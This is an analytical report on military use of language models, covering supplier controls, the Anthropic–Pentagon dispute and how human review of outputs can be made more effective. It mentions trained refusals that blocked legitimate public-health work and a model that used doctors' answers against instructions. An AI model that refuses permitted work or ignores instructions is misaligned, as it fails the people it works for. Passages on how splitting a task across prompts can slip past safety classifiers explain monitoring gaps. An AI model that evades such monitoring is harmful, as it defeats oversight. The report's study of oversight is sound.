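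This limit is sensible, but translation also involves judgement. The order "cover the bridge" could mean watching it or shooting at anything that crosses. A model that interpreted the order the second way would be making a decision about force, even though its job was only to translate. A good design would show the model's interpretation on a map and wait for the commander to confirm it, at least before any armed action.

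SpaceX and xAI also entered the Pentagon's drone swarm contest, and The Decoder contrasts their bid with OpenAI's limited role. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Made Pitch in Drone Swarm Contest During Pentagon Feud* (2026) reports that Anthropic submitted a proposal while it was arguing with the Pentagon over its red lines. Anthropic evidently did not object to all work on drone swarms. Bloomberg's *Google Drops Out of Pentagon Drone Swarm Contest After Advancing* (2026) reports that Google's entry was among the successful submissions, but the company withdrew on 11 February after an internal ethics review.

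According to AI CERTs, a training company, the contest's terms called for software that runs on local hardware without a connection. This account is weaker evidence than an official document, but if it is right, no entrant could have relied entirely on a cloud model. OpenAI's partner would have needed local software that could at least keep following the last order. The contest was to last about six months, and it is unclear whether it has produced a system that troops can use.

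A test by the US start-up Scout AI shows how such a system might divide the work. TechSpot reports that a model with more than 100 billion weights received the order, planned the mission and passed tasks to models of about 10 billion weights on a ground vehicle and its drones. Nobody intervened as the vehicle drove to its position and launched the drones, one of which blew up an unarmed truck. According to Uncrewed Systems Technology's *Swarm control*, the planning model submits its plan for approval before anything moves, then monitors the mission and adjusts the plan.

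Both accounts can be true if a person approved the plan and then only watched. The approval is worth less if the model can later change important parts of the plan, as with the new coordinates in the launcher case. The design also fits Anthropic's description of a gradient, because the large planning model could run in a data centre while the link lasts and the smaller ones could continue without it. Destroying a truck in a test is little evidence of how the system would cope with jamming, decoys or civilians nearby.

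### Where people are too slow

The Pentagon wants more automation partly because some attacks leave people little time to respond. Emil Michael, who runs its research and engineering, gave Pirate Wires (2026) the example of a hypersonic missile barrage that leaves 90 seconds. In another example, hundreds of drones descend on a base at night, and an AI-guided laser shoots them down while the soldiers sleep. He also mentioned Golden Dome, the planned US missile shield, which would be partly in space. AI might help it distinguish warheads from decoys and choose which weapon to fire.

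Michael sees little risk in this kind of autonomous missile defence because the interception happens in space and the target is an incoming weapon, according to SecurityWeek's *Pentagon's Chief Tech Officer Says He Clashed With AI Company Anthropic*. He said the military was developing procedures to allow different levels of autonomy depending on the risk.

His case is strong for missiles. A missile travelling at five times the speed of sound covers about 150 kilometres in 90 seconds. Firing at a decoy in space wastes an interceptor but is unlikely to kill anyone. Defending a base is riskier because friendly aircraft may be nearby, as they were in the Patriot accidents of 2003.

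Neither example clearly needs a language model. C-RAM already fires at incoming shells without one, and specialised software can sort radar signals much faster than a language model can write a sentence. The examples also do not establish where a model has to run. Ninety seconds is plenty of time to send a message to a data centre and get a reply, but a gun aiming at a drone 200 metres away needs its computer on site.

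Michael says Anthropic offered exceptions for both cases. He replied that he could not predict every exception a department of three million people might need, and asked for all lawful uses instead. He also claimed that Anthropic had told him to call whenever he needed another exception. Anthropic has called that claim "patently false".

Anthropic worried mainly about weapons other than missile defence. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in comments broadcast by WBUR (2026) that AI models still have a basic unpredictability that nobody has solved. He was also concerned about oversight of a large army of drones with no human soldiers to decide whom to shoot. Fear of such an army is a poor reason to leave a base without automatic missile defence, but the need for that defence does not justify the army. The phrase "all lawful uses" is a problem because it covers both missile defence and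 drone armies.

### Does the cloud-only term still hold?

Cloud-only access probably keeps a model out of weapons, but outsiders cannot check. On 3 March 2026, SiliconANGLE (2026) reported that the agreement allowed OpenAI's models only in "cloud networks". The contract extracts that OpenAI published do not include this term, which the company describes in a separate passage on deployment.

OpenAI's later policy statements leave out the cloud-only term. In July, OpenAI's *Our approach to government and national security partnerships* (2026) introduced principles that also apply to its existing Pentagon work. The post repeats the February restrictions on surveillance, autonomous weapons and high-stakes automated decisions, but does not mention the cloud. In late November, Broadband Breakfast's *Pentagon Hand Caroline Zier Now Leads OpenAI's Limits on Military Artificial Intelligence* (2026)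 still reported the ban on directing autonomous weapons. Omitting a term from a general statement does not cancel it, and neither side has announced a change.

The principles are looser than the February red line. OpenAI says in them that it does not rule out all uses related to targeting, but that systems that automate much of the process need closer scrutiny. It also says that appropriate human judgement does not require "a human decision on every discrete system action", but does require people to make informed decisions about the conditions of use, such as the type of target, the area and the duration.

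By that standard, a drone that chose its own targets within an area set by an officer might be acceptable. The February red line, read literally, would forbid OpenAI's technology from directing it. OpenAI calls the red line and the principles consistent, and they can be if the contract is stricter than the principles. But in that case, a future contract could drop both the red line and the cloud-only term and still comply with the principles.

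A lawsuit by The Intercept led to the release of more than 400 pages of Pentagon AI contracts, many of them heavily redacted. *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (Biddle, 2026) reports that one of the contracts reflects OpenAI's deployment on classified networks. The released text may not be final. *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No* (Biddle, 2026) reports that OpenAI and the Pentagon say another of the documents was a draft. A Justice Department lawyer had first confirmed that document as the signed version, then told The Intercept to disregard the confirmation.

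Even less is known about the other suppliers' terms. On 1 May the Pentagon signed agreements for its classified networks with seven companies, among them OpenAI, Google, SpaceX, Microsoft and Amazon, as Martin (2026) reports in *Pentagon inks deals with AI giants, but not Anthropic*. In a July letter, Senator Warren's office (2026) counted eight, including Oracle, and complained that the Pentagon had released "no meaningful information about contractual guardrails". OpenAI had asked the Pentagon to offer its February terms to every AI company, but there is no public sign that any of the others accepted a cloud-only limit.

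Such a limit would make little sense for two of the May suppliers, Nvidia and Reflection AI, because they offer open models. TechSpot notes that users can inspect Nvidia's models and modify them for particular defence systems. A military unit with suitable hardware could run a copy in a truck or on a drone. Even if OpenAI keeps refusing edge deployment, the Pentagon can therefore plan an operation with OpenAI's models and use another supplier's to carry it out.

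## Can the supplier see or stop how its model is used?

A supplier can enforce a ban on a use of its model in three ways. It can train the model to refuse, run safeguards while the model is in use, or write the ban into the contract and end the contract if the customer breaks it. Anthropic relied mainly on the contract for its military restrictions and could see almost nothing of what the Pentagon did with its models. OpenAI says it can see and do considerably more, but has published few details.

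### What Anthropic could see of Claude Gov

The most detailed public account of a supplier's access comes from Anthropic's lawsuit in the US District Court for the Northern District of California. The court treated it as undisputed that, after handing Claude Gov to the Pentagon or one of its main contractors, Anthropic could not read users' prompts, change the model or shut it down.

The model's weights were fixed, so it could not change by itself. Anthropic could not send out an update as a phone maker does, and had to train a new model to replace the old one completely. Before each new model went into service, the Pentagon and the cloud companies tested it, partly by giving it prompts that imitated real tasks and comparing its replies with people's. Anthropic answered questions and requests about these tests but did not run or supervise them.

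The commercial version of Claude has safeguards that look for harmful activity in real time and can sometimes intervene. Claude Gov had only a limited monitor, which gave prompts risk scores and recorded them. The monitor could not block replies, and Anthropic could not read the scores. It is unclear whether anyone at the Pentagon read them.

Anthropic's only remaining control was its usage policy, which limits how customers may use its model. The version for the Pentagon's partners allowed the analysis of foreign intelligence, offensive cyber operations and some intelligence collection. It prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. The court called this policy a purely contractual limit, which Anthropic had no technical means to enforce. If a unit had let Claude choose targets for a drone without human involvement, Anthropic could have found out only from others,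 such as a contractor, a journalist or a whistleblower.

A supplier that cannot see how its model is used has to ask, and the customer may take the question as a threat. In early 2026, an Anthropic executive asked a contractor about the use of Claude in a military operation abroad. Media reports in the court record said that the company had raised concerns with Palantir about the 3 January raid that captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026). Anthropic suggested that the episode was a misunderstanding, and Amodei told the Pentagon that the company had no objection to the use. But Emil Michael, the under secretary who negotiated with Anthropic, cited the question as a reason to fear that the company might make its software stop working.

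Training still works on networks the supplier cannot see, because a model trained to refuse a request will usually refuse it wherever it runs. The D.C. Circuit's ruling in a second lawsuit, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), describes how Anthropic trains Claude not to help make biological, chemical, nuclear or radiological weapons. Anthropic also trains Claude to follow a written set of principles that the company calls a constitution.

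Trained refusals can also stop legitimate work. In 2025 the commercial version of Claude refused some prompts from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, the US public health agency, possibly because a question about a dangerous germ looks much the same whether a terrorist or an epidemiologist asks it. Anthropic worked with the agency and its technology partners to fix the problem, and the district court found no sign that the agency was dissatisfied with the result.

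### What OpenAI says it can see and do

In its February account of its Pentagon agreement, OpenAI says it keeps "full discretion" over its safety stack, the technical safeguards that include its models' safety training and the filters on their inputs and outputs. The filters include classifiers, smaller models that label prompts or outputs, for instance as permitted or prohibited. OpenAI says it runs these classifiers itself and can update them. It also promises that engineers with security clearances will help the government and that cleared safety researchers will be "in the loop". It says these measures together let it "independently verify" that nobody crosses its red lines.

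| | Claude Gov, according to the court's undisputed facts | OpenAI's models on classified networks, according to OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Can the supplier read prompts? | No | Not stated |
| Can it change or shut down a model in use? | No | It can update the classifiers; not stated for the model |
| What does the monitoring do? | Records risk scores that the supplier cannot read | Checks for breaches of the red lines; not stated whether it blocks them |
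| Does the model have safety training? | Yes | Yes |
| What do the supplier's staff do? | Provide the model and respond to the Pentagon's feedback | Help the government use the model and improve its safeguards |
| What is the main contractual rule? | No mass surveillance of Americans or lethal autonomous warfare | All lawful purposes, with some specific limits |

The second row may matter less than it seems, because a company that controls a filter able to block a model's inputs or outputs can stop the model's work without changing the model.

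OpenAI has not said publicly what happens when a classifier flags a prompt. The software could block the answer, alert a person or log the flag. If it only logs the flag, it would resemble Claude Gov's monitor, except that OpenAI's staff could presumably read the log.

Classified prompts cannot leave a classified network, so an OpenAI employee in an ordinary office could not read one that had been flagged. Someone with the right clearance would have to read it on that network, and would need separate permission if it came from a Special Access Program. It is not publicly known how many cleared employees OpenAI has, or whether the Pentagon lets them read what officers type.

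It is also unclear how freely OpenAI can update a classifier. Staff have to carry each update onto an air-gapped network, and the Pentagon normally tests software before it runs on classified systems. If the Pentagon has to approve each update, it can delay or refuse a stricter filter, which leaves OpenAI with less discretion than it appears to have. ChatGPT has also been added to Maven, where users work through Palantir's software. OpenAI's classifiers may receive only the text that this software passes to the model.

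No team of researchers could approve every reply on a system as busy as Maven, so "in the loop" cannot have its usual meaning here. OpenAI also says that its researchers will "help improve systems over time", which describes advisers who look at patterns and adjust the safeguards. This work is useful, but the researchers are unlikely to notice a faulty answer while an officer is relying on it.

On 2 March OpenAI announced that the Pentagon's intelligence agencies, such as the National Security Agency, would not use its services without a new agreement. This limit is much easier to check because it depends on who the customer is, so nobody has to interpret a prompt to enforce it.

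Amodei dismissed OpenAI's safety layer as "safety theater" in a memo to his staff. The news site The Information published the memo, and the district court quotes it. Amodei was describing a competitor's deal, and he reportedly wrote the memo on 27 February, hours after the Pentagon had said it would cut ties with Anthropic. OpenAI or the Pentagon could easily rebut his criticism by publishing what the classifiers do when they find a violation.

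### What a classifier can infer

A classifier scores how likely a piece of text is to belong to a category, such as "choosing a target". The developer sets a threshold, and the classifier flags any text that scores above it.

In the warehouse case, the classifier would surely give the planner's request for strike options a high score. OpenAI could then see that somebody was using the model for targeting, but the contract allows targeting. To detect a breach of the clause on human control, the classifier would need information about whether a person reviewed the answer, where the answer went next and which rule applied. The prompt contains none of this. It could be identical whether a planner spends an hour checking the model's choice or a program forwards that choice straight to a drone.

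Adding "an officer will review this" to the prompt would prove nothing, because a program can add that sentence automatically.

Surveillance is hard to recognise for similar reasons. A request to find regular meetings in a list of phone locations looks the same whether the phones belong to foreign soldiers or to Americans. The classifier also cannot detect whether a court has approved the search. Splitting a forbidden task across several prompts can hide it, whether or not the user intends to. A user might ask in one prompt which building appears in a photograph, in another for its coordinates, and in a third for the range of a missile. A system that examined an account's full history might connect the three prompts, but only if they all came from that account.

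When a model works as an agent, the classifier can also read the commands it issues, and a command to send coordinates to a drone is much more informative than a question about a building. Timing can also show a lack of review. If software requests 500 targets in a minute and acts on all of them in the next, no single officer can have reviewed them. The Pentagon could also have its software attach a digitally signed record of approval to each request, which would show the supplier that someone had given approval, but not whether they had read anything first.

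Even when a classifier recognises a category well, most of its flags will be false alarms if violations are rare enough. Suppose that users send a million prompts a day and 100 of them break the rules. A classifier that catches 95% of violations and wrongly flags 1% of everything else will flag 95 real violations and about 10,000 permitted prompts, so fewer than one flag in a hundred will be correct. If each flag takes two minutes to review, cleared staff would need about 336 hours a day to review them all, which would take 34 people working ten-hour shifts.

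Blocking every flagged prompt automatically would save that labour but would stop 10,000 permitted requests a day. A higher threshold for flagging would reduce the false alarms but let more violations through. Agents are especially vulnerable to false alarms because one blocked step can halt a whole job. If a filter wrongly blocks one step in a thousand and the errors are independent, an agent that needs 300 steps has about a 26% chance of being blocked at least once.

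### The Anthropic dispute

The Pentagon's conflict with Anthropic began in autumn 2025, during talks about putting Claude on GenAI.mil. The Pentagon wanted Anthropic to drop its usage restrictions and allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of them but kept the bans on lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. According to the US District Court for the Northern District of California, Anthropic argued that Claude could not yet carry out such warfare reliably, and that AI allows kinds of surveillance that existing law was not written to address.

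Pentagon spokesman Sean Parnell said in February that the department had "no interest" in mass surveillance of Americans, which he called illegal, or in autonomous weapons without human involvement, according to Fox News' *US military confirms use of 'advanced AI tools' in Iran conflict*. The argument was largely about who decides how the model is used. At a meeting on 24 February, Defense Secretary Hegseth told Anthropic that its concerns were understandable but that other suppliers "would never hold any veto power" over the department. He set a deadline of 27 February. Anthropic refused, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its products, and Hegseth declared the company a supply-chain risk.

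Such a designation lets the Pentagon exclude a supplier whose products could endanger its information systems. Hegseth used two laws with different definitions, and Anthropic challenged each designation in a different court:

- A law from 2010 covers the risk that "an adversary" may sabotage or otherwise "subvert" a national security system. On 27 August, Judge Rita Lin of the California court struck down the designation under this law.
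- A law from 2018 covers the risk that "any person" may sabotage or "otherwise manipulate" a product so as to deny or disrupt its function, among other things. On 25 September, the D.C. Circuit upheld the designation under this law by two votes to one.

Lin found that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for criticising it, and had failed to meet the requirements of the 2010 law. The government had first claimed that Anthropic could interfere with Claude through a back door. By August it had dropped that claim and conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model, which left only the argument that it could not trust Anthropic. Lin found this argument hard to reconcile with the Pentagon's behaviour. On 4 March, a day after the formal designation, Michael had emailed Amodei about the latest contract draft, saying "I think we are very close here."

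The majority at the appeals court, the D.C. Circuit, reached the opposite result, and its reasoning did not depend on a back door. Judge Gregory Katsas, joined by Judge Neomi Rao, wrote that the 2018 law "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it", as quoted in Bot Mutiny. The judges reasoned that Anthropic shapes each new version's behaviour through training, and that the Pentagon cannot keep using old models "trapped in amber". Katsas had made the same point at the hearing in May, saying that AI three months later would be "totally different", according to Axios' *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments* (2026). The court also noted that built-in restrictions had stopped Claude more than once from doing what government users asked. The majority feared "overly constrained AI models shutting down unexpectedly" and ruining military operations, Reuters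 reports.

Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. She read "manipulate" in the light of the words around it, such as "sabotage", and concluded that it requires intentionally subversive and deceptive acts. On her reading, a company that openly enforces a restriction it has told the customer about does not manipulate anything. (The summary in Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, a database entry on the case, has her arguing that Anthropic did fit the law's definition. This is probably a slip for "did not", since the passages that Bot Mutiny quotes from her dissent argue the reverse.)

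The two courts agree more about the technology than about the law. Judge Lin considered whether Anthropic could interfere with a model already in use, which it could not, while Judge Katsas considered whether it could influence the next model, which it obviously can. Every other company that trains models can do the same, so his argument is very broad. CCIA, a technology industry association that joined a brief supporting Anthropic, warns in *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) that the ruling widens what counts as a supply-chain risk and makes contractors' position less certain.

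The Pentagon's own testing weakens the majority's argument. If a new version of Claude refused to plan an air raid, testers could discover this before anyone relied on it, and the Pentagon could keep the old version or buy from a competitor. Tests cannot cover every request a war might produce, and at the hearing Rao called the model "a fundamental black box", according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*. She was right that testing leaves some uncertainty, but the same would be true of ChatGPT or Grok.

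On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026) reports the company's argument that the ruling gives the defense secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, even without evidence of hostility. Frazier's *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc* (2026) criticises the majority for relying on a dictionary for key parts of its ruling, when Congress's own words suggest that it had other threats in mind. The request was still pending on 20 November, when Morse's *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* (2026) predicted that the full court would probably agree to it, citing three major cases since 2018 in which the court reversed rulings that favoured the executive branch.

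Even if Anthropic won its case completely, the Pentagon would not have to put Claude back on military networks, because Lin accepted in the ruling that the Pentagon may choose any AI supplier it likes.

### Could OpenAI block a use the Pentagon considers lawful?

OpenAI's contract lets the Pentagon use its models for "all lawful purposes", but OpenAI says it controls the filters. The two conflict if a filter blocks a lawful use.

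Suppose senior officials approve a weapon that chooses its own targets, as Directive 3000.09 allows, and want an OpenAI model to direct it from a data centre. The contract's clause on human control probably permits this, but OpenAI's red line forbids it. If a classifier blocked the model's commands, the Pentagon could complain that it was being denied a lawful use it had paid for. OpenAI could reply that it has discretion over the safety stack, but that discretion appears in its own description of the deal and not in the contract language it has published.

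The published language gives OpenAI one argument, because it makes lawful use subject to "operational requirements, and well-established safety and oversight protocols". OpenAI could say that its classifiers are part of those protocols. The Pentagon could answer that the phrase means its own procedures, and that "operational requirements" are for commanders to define. Without the full contract, it is hard to say who would win.

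The appeals ruling strengthens the Pentagon's position. If OpenAI can update filters on a live system, it has more power to deny the military a function than Anthropic had with Claude Gov, and the majority held that good motives are no defence. Henderson warned that Anthropic's presumed replacement would have to accept the defense secretary's demands or risk the same designation. OpenAI is safer for now because it accepted the "all lawful purposes" term, and the majority emphasised that the Pentagon had excluded Anthropic for refusing a contract term the Pentagon considered essential. But OpenAI could lose that protection if it blocked uses the Pentagon regarded as lawful.

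OpenAI's safeguards are therefore more dependable against uses that both OpenAI and the Pentagon reject, such as a rogue employee asking the model to track an ex-wife, than against uses on which the two disagree. OpenAI could still end the contract if the Pentagon broke its terms, but a lawful use that OpenAI dislikes may not break them.

### Google, xAI and the other suppliers

Much less is publicly known about other suppliers. Hegseth's remark that they would never hold a veto is informative, but the source is Anthropic's head of policy, who was in the room. The government did not dispute her account, and the remark is consistent with Hegseth's January memorandum on "any lawful use" terms.

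A supplier that gives up its veto can still keep filters. It might accept every lawful use on paper and still deliver a model that refuses some requests because of its training, as happened at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention. How much control Google or xAI keeps depends on whether its terms let the Pentagon demand changes to the filters or a model trained to refuse less, and whether the company learns what its filters have blocked. The Intercept reported that the Pentagon asked OpenAI for AI designed to rarely refuse requests, which suggests that refusals are part of the negotiations.

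OpenAI claims that other AI companies have reduced or removed their guardrails for national security customers and rely mainly on usage policies. It doesn't name the companies, and it has an interest in looking stricter than its competitors. The court's findings about Claude Gov partly support the claim, because the monitor could not intervene and the two military restrictions depended only on the contract.

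Suppliers of open models, such as Nvidia and Reflection AI, have the least control, because the Pentagon can retrain a downloaded model to remove its refusals. A licence may still forbid certain uses, but the supplier would find it even harder than Anthropic did to detect them.

A company can also refuse a particular job in advance, as Google did when it left the drone-swarm contest after an ethics review. This requires no access to a classified network, but it works only for projects with a specified purpose. Users of a general-purpose model on a classified network might switch from summarising fuel reports to ranking targets on the same day, without asking the supplier for permission.

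### Control and dependence

If a supplier has enough access to enforce its limits, a dispute, a faulty update or an intruder in its systems could interrupt military work. This is the best argument against supplier control, and it doesn't depend on distrust of any particular company. If a filter update doubles the rate of false alarms, every headquarters that uses the model could have twice as many legitimate requests blocked the next day, perhaps in the middle of an operation.

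Thayer (2026) of the America First Policy Institute, who filed a brief supporting the government, argues in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* that Lin gave too little weight to the uncertainty created when the supplier of a critical system reserves control over lawful military uses. Stanciuc (2026), in *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic*, reports that the appeals court's majority similarly wrote that the president and the defense secretary must balance the competing risks. Unlike an AI company's executives, these officials are accountable to voters and Congress, at least in principle. But a department is accountable mainly to itself if it alone decides which uses are lawful, keeps the contracts secret and runs the only monitoring.

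Anthropic could not switch Claude Gov off, which gave the Pentagon considerable day-to-day independence. But the slow move to other suppliers showed how much the Pentagon still depended on the model. Katsas's remark about the next three months describes another kind of dependence, on new versions. A copy that is no longer updated keeps working after the supplier leaves, but it falls behind the models that other countries can buy or build.

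The Pentagon now uses several suppliers, which reduces this dependence but also weakens each supplier's limits. If OpenAI's filter blocks a request, an officer with access to Grok can try the same request there, and neither company may know that this happened.

Some arrangements would give the supplier partial control. Its filter could send alerts without blocking anything, so a false alarm would not stop an operation. The Pentagon could test each filter update before it took effect and keep the previous version ready. A military unit with a legitimate but unusual task could get an exception in advance, for a fixed period, so it would not have to call the supplier during an attack. But with alerts alone, the supplier would learn of a forbidden strike only after it had happened, and only if an employee with a security clearance picked out that alert from thousands of false ones.

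## What makes review more effective?

Suppliers cannot catch individual mistakes because they see too little of how the military uses their models, so that work falls mainly to the armed forces. Giving reviewers more time helps only if they use it for checks that could prove the model wrong. Several measures can make such checks more likely, though the evidence is again mostly about doctors and members of the public, not military staff.

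### Judging before seeing the model's answer

Reviewers who write down their own answer first, as the West Point cadets did, can compare it with the model's. Software can enforce this by hiding the model's answer until the reviewer commits to one, which psychologists call a cognitive forcing function. According to the research summary in *AI Watchdog* (2026), this reduces automation bias more reliably than explanations do, at least in one-off decisions. But the summary also mentions an experiment in which 373 people judged the risk of violence by psychiatric patients. Three cognitive forcing functions failed to make them less biased by AI recommendations, especially those who don't much enjoy hard thinking.

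In *From Tool to Teammate*, Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2025) tested whether 70 American doctors did better when they saw a customised GPT-4's analysis before or after writing their own answers. Doctors who saw the analysis first finished with 85%. The others averaged 75% on their own, then gave their answers to the model, received a comparison and finished with 82%. The difference between the final scores could easily be chance. Among doctors who followed the instructions, answering first took 723 seconds per case and seeing the analysis first took 631.

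This evidence against judging first is weaker than it seems. The model alone scored at least 87%, so agreeing with it was usually a good strategy, and the researchers did not plant errors for the doctors to catch. The transcripts also suggested the model had used the doctors' answers in its supposedly independent analysis, despite instructions not to. A headquarters that wants two separate opinions should therefore keep the analyst's answer out of the prompt.

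An analyst who hasn't read the reports can't write down an answer, but can instead list the facts that would change the decision, such as whether anyone lives in the building, and then look for each one. This might take five minutes. It would not help with a danger that nobody thinks of, and there seems to be no published test of it.

### Links that also show what is missing

Linking each claim to its source makes checking easier, which seems to matter a great deal. *AI Watchdog* cites five studies with 731 participants in which explanations reduced over-reliance only when checking took less effort than doing the task alone. A language model's written analysis is a poor substitute for these links. In *From Text to Trust* (2025), adding such analysis to an AI recommendation did not significantly change people's accuracy or their reliance on the AI.

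Before their main experiment, Kim and colleagues watched 16 people answer questions with ChatGPT. Participants reached the right answer 11 times after ChatGPT had given a wrong one, and in seven of these cases they had checked sources. They looked at sources in 30 cases overall, and in four of those they still gave ChatGPT's wrong answer. These numbers are too small for reliable rates. In the later, larger experiment, most people never clicked on a link.

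An analyst who spends a minute on each of 20 links needs 20 minutes to check them, or less if each link leads to the exact sentence. The analyst still has to decide whether to believe the source, and an informant who lied last month may be telling the truth today. *Show me the evidence* (2026), a study of AI-supported fact-checking, notes that credibility is notoriously hard to build into such software because it is variable and subjective.

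Links cannot reveal an omission, because a missing sentence has no link. The software can partly address this by listing every report that the summary does not cite. In the warehouse case, that list would have included the informant's note about the families. The list would still not show details that the model left out of the reports it did cite.

### Confidence based on testing

A model that is asked how sure it is will produce a number, but nobody should rely on that number until tests have compared it with the model's actual accuracy. A measured error rate is more useful. For example, a label on each summary could state that this version of the model left out an important detail in 4% of tests with similar reports.

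Error rates given to reviewers should be measured on the model version they use and the kind of task they check. Kane and Chaudhry cite a 2025 benchmark on which leading models invented answers to roughly 27% to 85% of short factual questions. Newer models presumably do better, but even an up-to-date score on trivia would be a poor guide to how accurately a model summarizes intercepted calls.

Testers need days or weeks to produce the label, but reading it takes seconds. The West Point cadets trusted a well-tested adviser more, so people with some training may respond sensibly to such labels. However, an analyst cannot tell from a 4% error rate which summaries are wrong.

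Commands also need to agree on how much confidence a strike requires. The DoD Inspector General (2026) found that the Joint Staff had included standard terms for confidence throughout its doctrine, but had not standardised the level of confidence an officer needs before treating a target as positively identified. The Joint Staff replied that its task had been to standardise only the terms. Without a common threshold, one command could strike on evidence that another would consider too weak.

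### Planted errors

Airport security services test screeners by inserting fake images of guns and bombs into X-rays of luggage. A headquarters could test reviewers in the same way, by deleting an important detail from a summary or changing a date and recording whether they notice. *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) cites a paper on using "reliance drills" to monitor how much people depend on AI, but there seem to be no published results of such tests with military staff.

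Suppose a unit plants 20 errors in a month and its reviewers catch 14, or 70%. If they also find seven real errors, the unit can estimate that there were about ten (7 ÷ 0.7) and that reviewers missed about three. The estimate assumes that planted errors are as hard to spot as real ones. It is also rough, because catching 14 out of 20 is consistent with a true catch rate from about 46% to 88%.

At ten minutes per review, the 20 planted errors would take a little over three hours of reviewers' time, plus the time to write them. Somebody has to remove each error before it can influence a real decision. Planting errors might also keep reviewers alert, but a unit that plants only wrong dates won't learn whether its reviewers notice missing families.

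### Training

Training can teach analysts how models fail, but a short lesson in questioning models may achieve little. Kim and colleagues gave 16 participants examples of follow-up prompts, such as asking the model why its answer might be wrong, and had them answer the same questions again. The participants gave the same final answer in 44 of 47 cases.

The Joint Special Operations Command developed training in cognitive bias and made it part of mission rehearsals, according to the inspector general. The Army revived a school for red teams, groups that look for flaws in a plan from an independent or enemy point of view. Its first course ran for almost six weeks in 2023. The inspector general gives no figures on whether graduates identify targets more accurately. Even well-trained analysts are limited by the time and information they have.

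### What the organisation can do

A headquarters can spend most of its reviewing time on outputs that could do grave and irreversible harm, just as it can make an agent wait for approval only before irreversible actions. Suppose a section has 40 staff-hours a day to check 400 summaries. Dividing the time equally gives each summary six minutes. If 20 of the summaries feed target files and get an hour each, the other 380 still get about three minutes each. The case for sorting rests on this arithmetic, not on experiments. However, a summary written for a supply convoy and checked for only three minutes may end up in a target file a week later. Reviewers should therefore check a summary again before each new use.

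*Testing each version.* A new version of a model can be better on average but omit rare details more often. Testers can run every version through a fixed set of cases with known answers. If a version handles 300 cases without a serious omission, its true rate of serious omissions on similar cases is probably below 1%. Analysts could need weeks to write the set, though running it may take hours. The set cannot cover situations that nobody expected.

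Kane and Chaudhry report that the Pentagon's January 2026 strategy requires the department to adopt leading models within 30 days of release. The strategy also created a Barrier Removal Board that can waive testing rules unless they are in statute. Thirty days is long enough to run existing tests but leaves little time to investigate a surprising result. Kane and Chaudhry add that NSPM-11, the president's June memorandum, calls for reliable and controllable AI but doesn't name an office to ensure it or direct money to the work.

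To reconstruct a decision, investigators need a log of the prompt, the source documents, the model version, the output, any edits and the name of whoever approved it. Software can record all this automatically, with almost no staff time. In the warehouse case, a log would show that the model received the informant's note but left it out of its output. The log would not have stopped that strike, and it could help prevent another only if someone read it.

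One named officer should be responsible for each use of a language model and have the power to suspend it. According to the inspector general, the Pentagon's plan for reducing civilian harm lacked clear responsibility. Its steering committee did not assign responsibility for the plan's 133 actions until December 2024, after the final year had begun, and then assigned some of them to "combatant commands" rather than to a named person. The Joint Staff disputes this criticism. Naming an officer is quick, but the officer also needs authority and staff to do much more than take the blame.

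Outside auditors, who do not report to the commander, can describe failures that subordinates might hide. The DoD Inspector General's earlier *Evaluation of the Effectiveness of the Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office* listed two recommendations, and the auditors had already verified that the office had carried out one of them. But audits are slow and depend on access. The inspector general began the civilian-harm evaluation in October 2024 and published it in May 2026. Officials refused to let the auditors observe a steering committee meeting or use the tool that tracked progress, and both recommendations were still unresolved at publication.

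### The US institutions that do this work

Congress created the office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation in 1983, after scandals such as the M16 rifle's malfunctions in Vietnam. The office independently oversees tests of whether weapons work in realistic conditions. In May 2025 Hegseth ordered it to shrink to 30 civilians, 15 military personnel and one senior leader (Military Times, 2025). In an August 2026 letter, members of Congress said the reduction cut the office's authorised civilian posts from 126 to 30 and its budget by almost 80% (Office of Senator Warren, 2026).

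In *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026), the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress, studied the effects of the cut. Its table shows only 89 civilian posts before the cut, perhaps because GAO counts them differently. The total fell to 30 in June 2025 and rose to 45 by January 2026. The number of programmes the office oversees fell from 265 to 173. On these figures, each post covered about three programmes before the cut, almost six just after it and almost four by January.

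Staff told GAO that they now had more programmes, some in fields they did not know well. They also lost access to test data for about two months when work on a support contract stopped. GAO acknowledged that the changes had streamlined some processes. It is unclear how many of the 173 programmes use language models, and software that only summarises reports may not count as a weapon programme.

The Pentagon's office for "Responsible AI", its term for safe and trustworthy AI, had filled three of its ten authorised posts by February 2026, according to *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department's ambitions* (Oliverio, 2026). The council that coordinates this work did not meet from late 2024 until August 2025 and still has no charter, according to the GAO findings summarised in Bot Mutiny's *Pentagon Responsible AI* (2026). Officials blamed other priorities, including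 a toolkit for generative AI. Four parts of the department told GAO that collaboration would have helped to solve problems they had during the gap. The Pentagon agreed with both of GAO's recommendations.

The parent office, which leads AI policy for the whole department, also moved down a level in August 2025 and now reports to an under secretary instead of the deputy secretary, according to GAO's *Artificial Intelligence*.

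The civilian-harm programme had applied several of these measures to targeting, including red teams and bias training, and was building a shared database of incidents. Its Civilian Protection Center of Excellence shrank from 40 staff in January 2025 to nine by the end of the year, according to a report shared with The Intercept (2026). The Army stopped funding the database and the red-team instructors. The database as it stood may not have been a great loss, since the inspector general says users found it unusable in tests. The Intercept also reports that the Pentagon was developing an AI assistant, which would itself need review, to speed up civilian-harm assessments.

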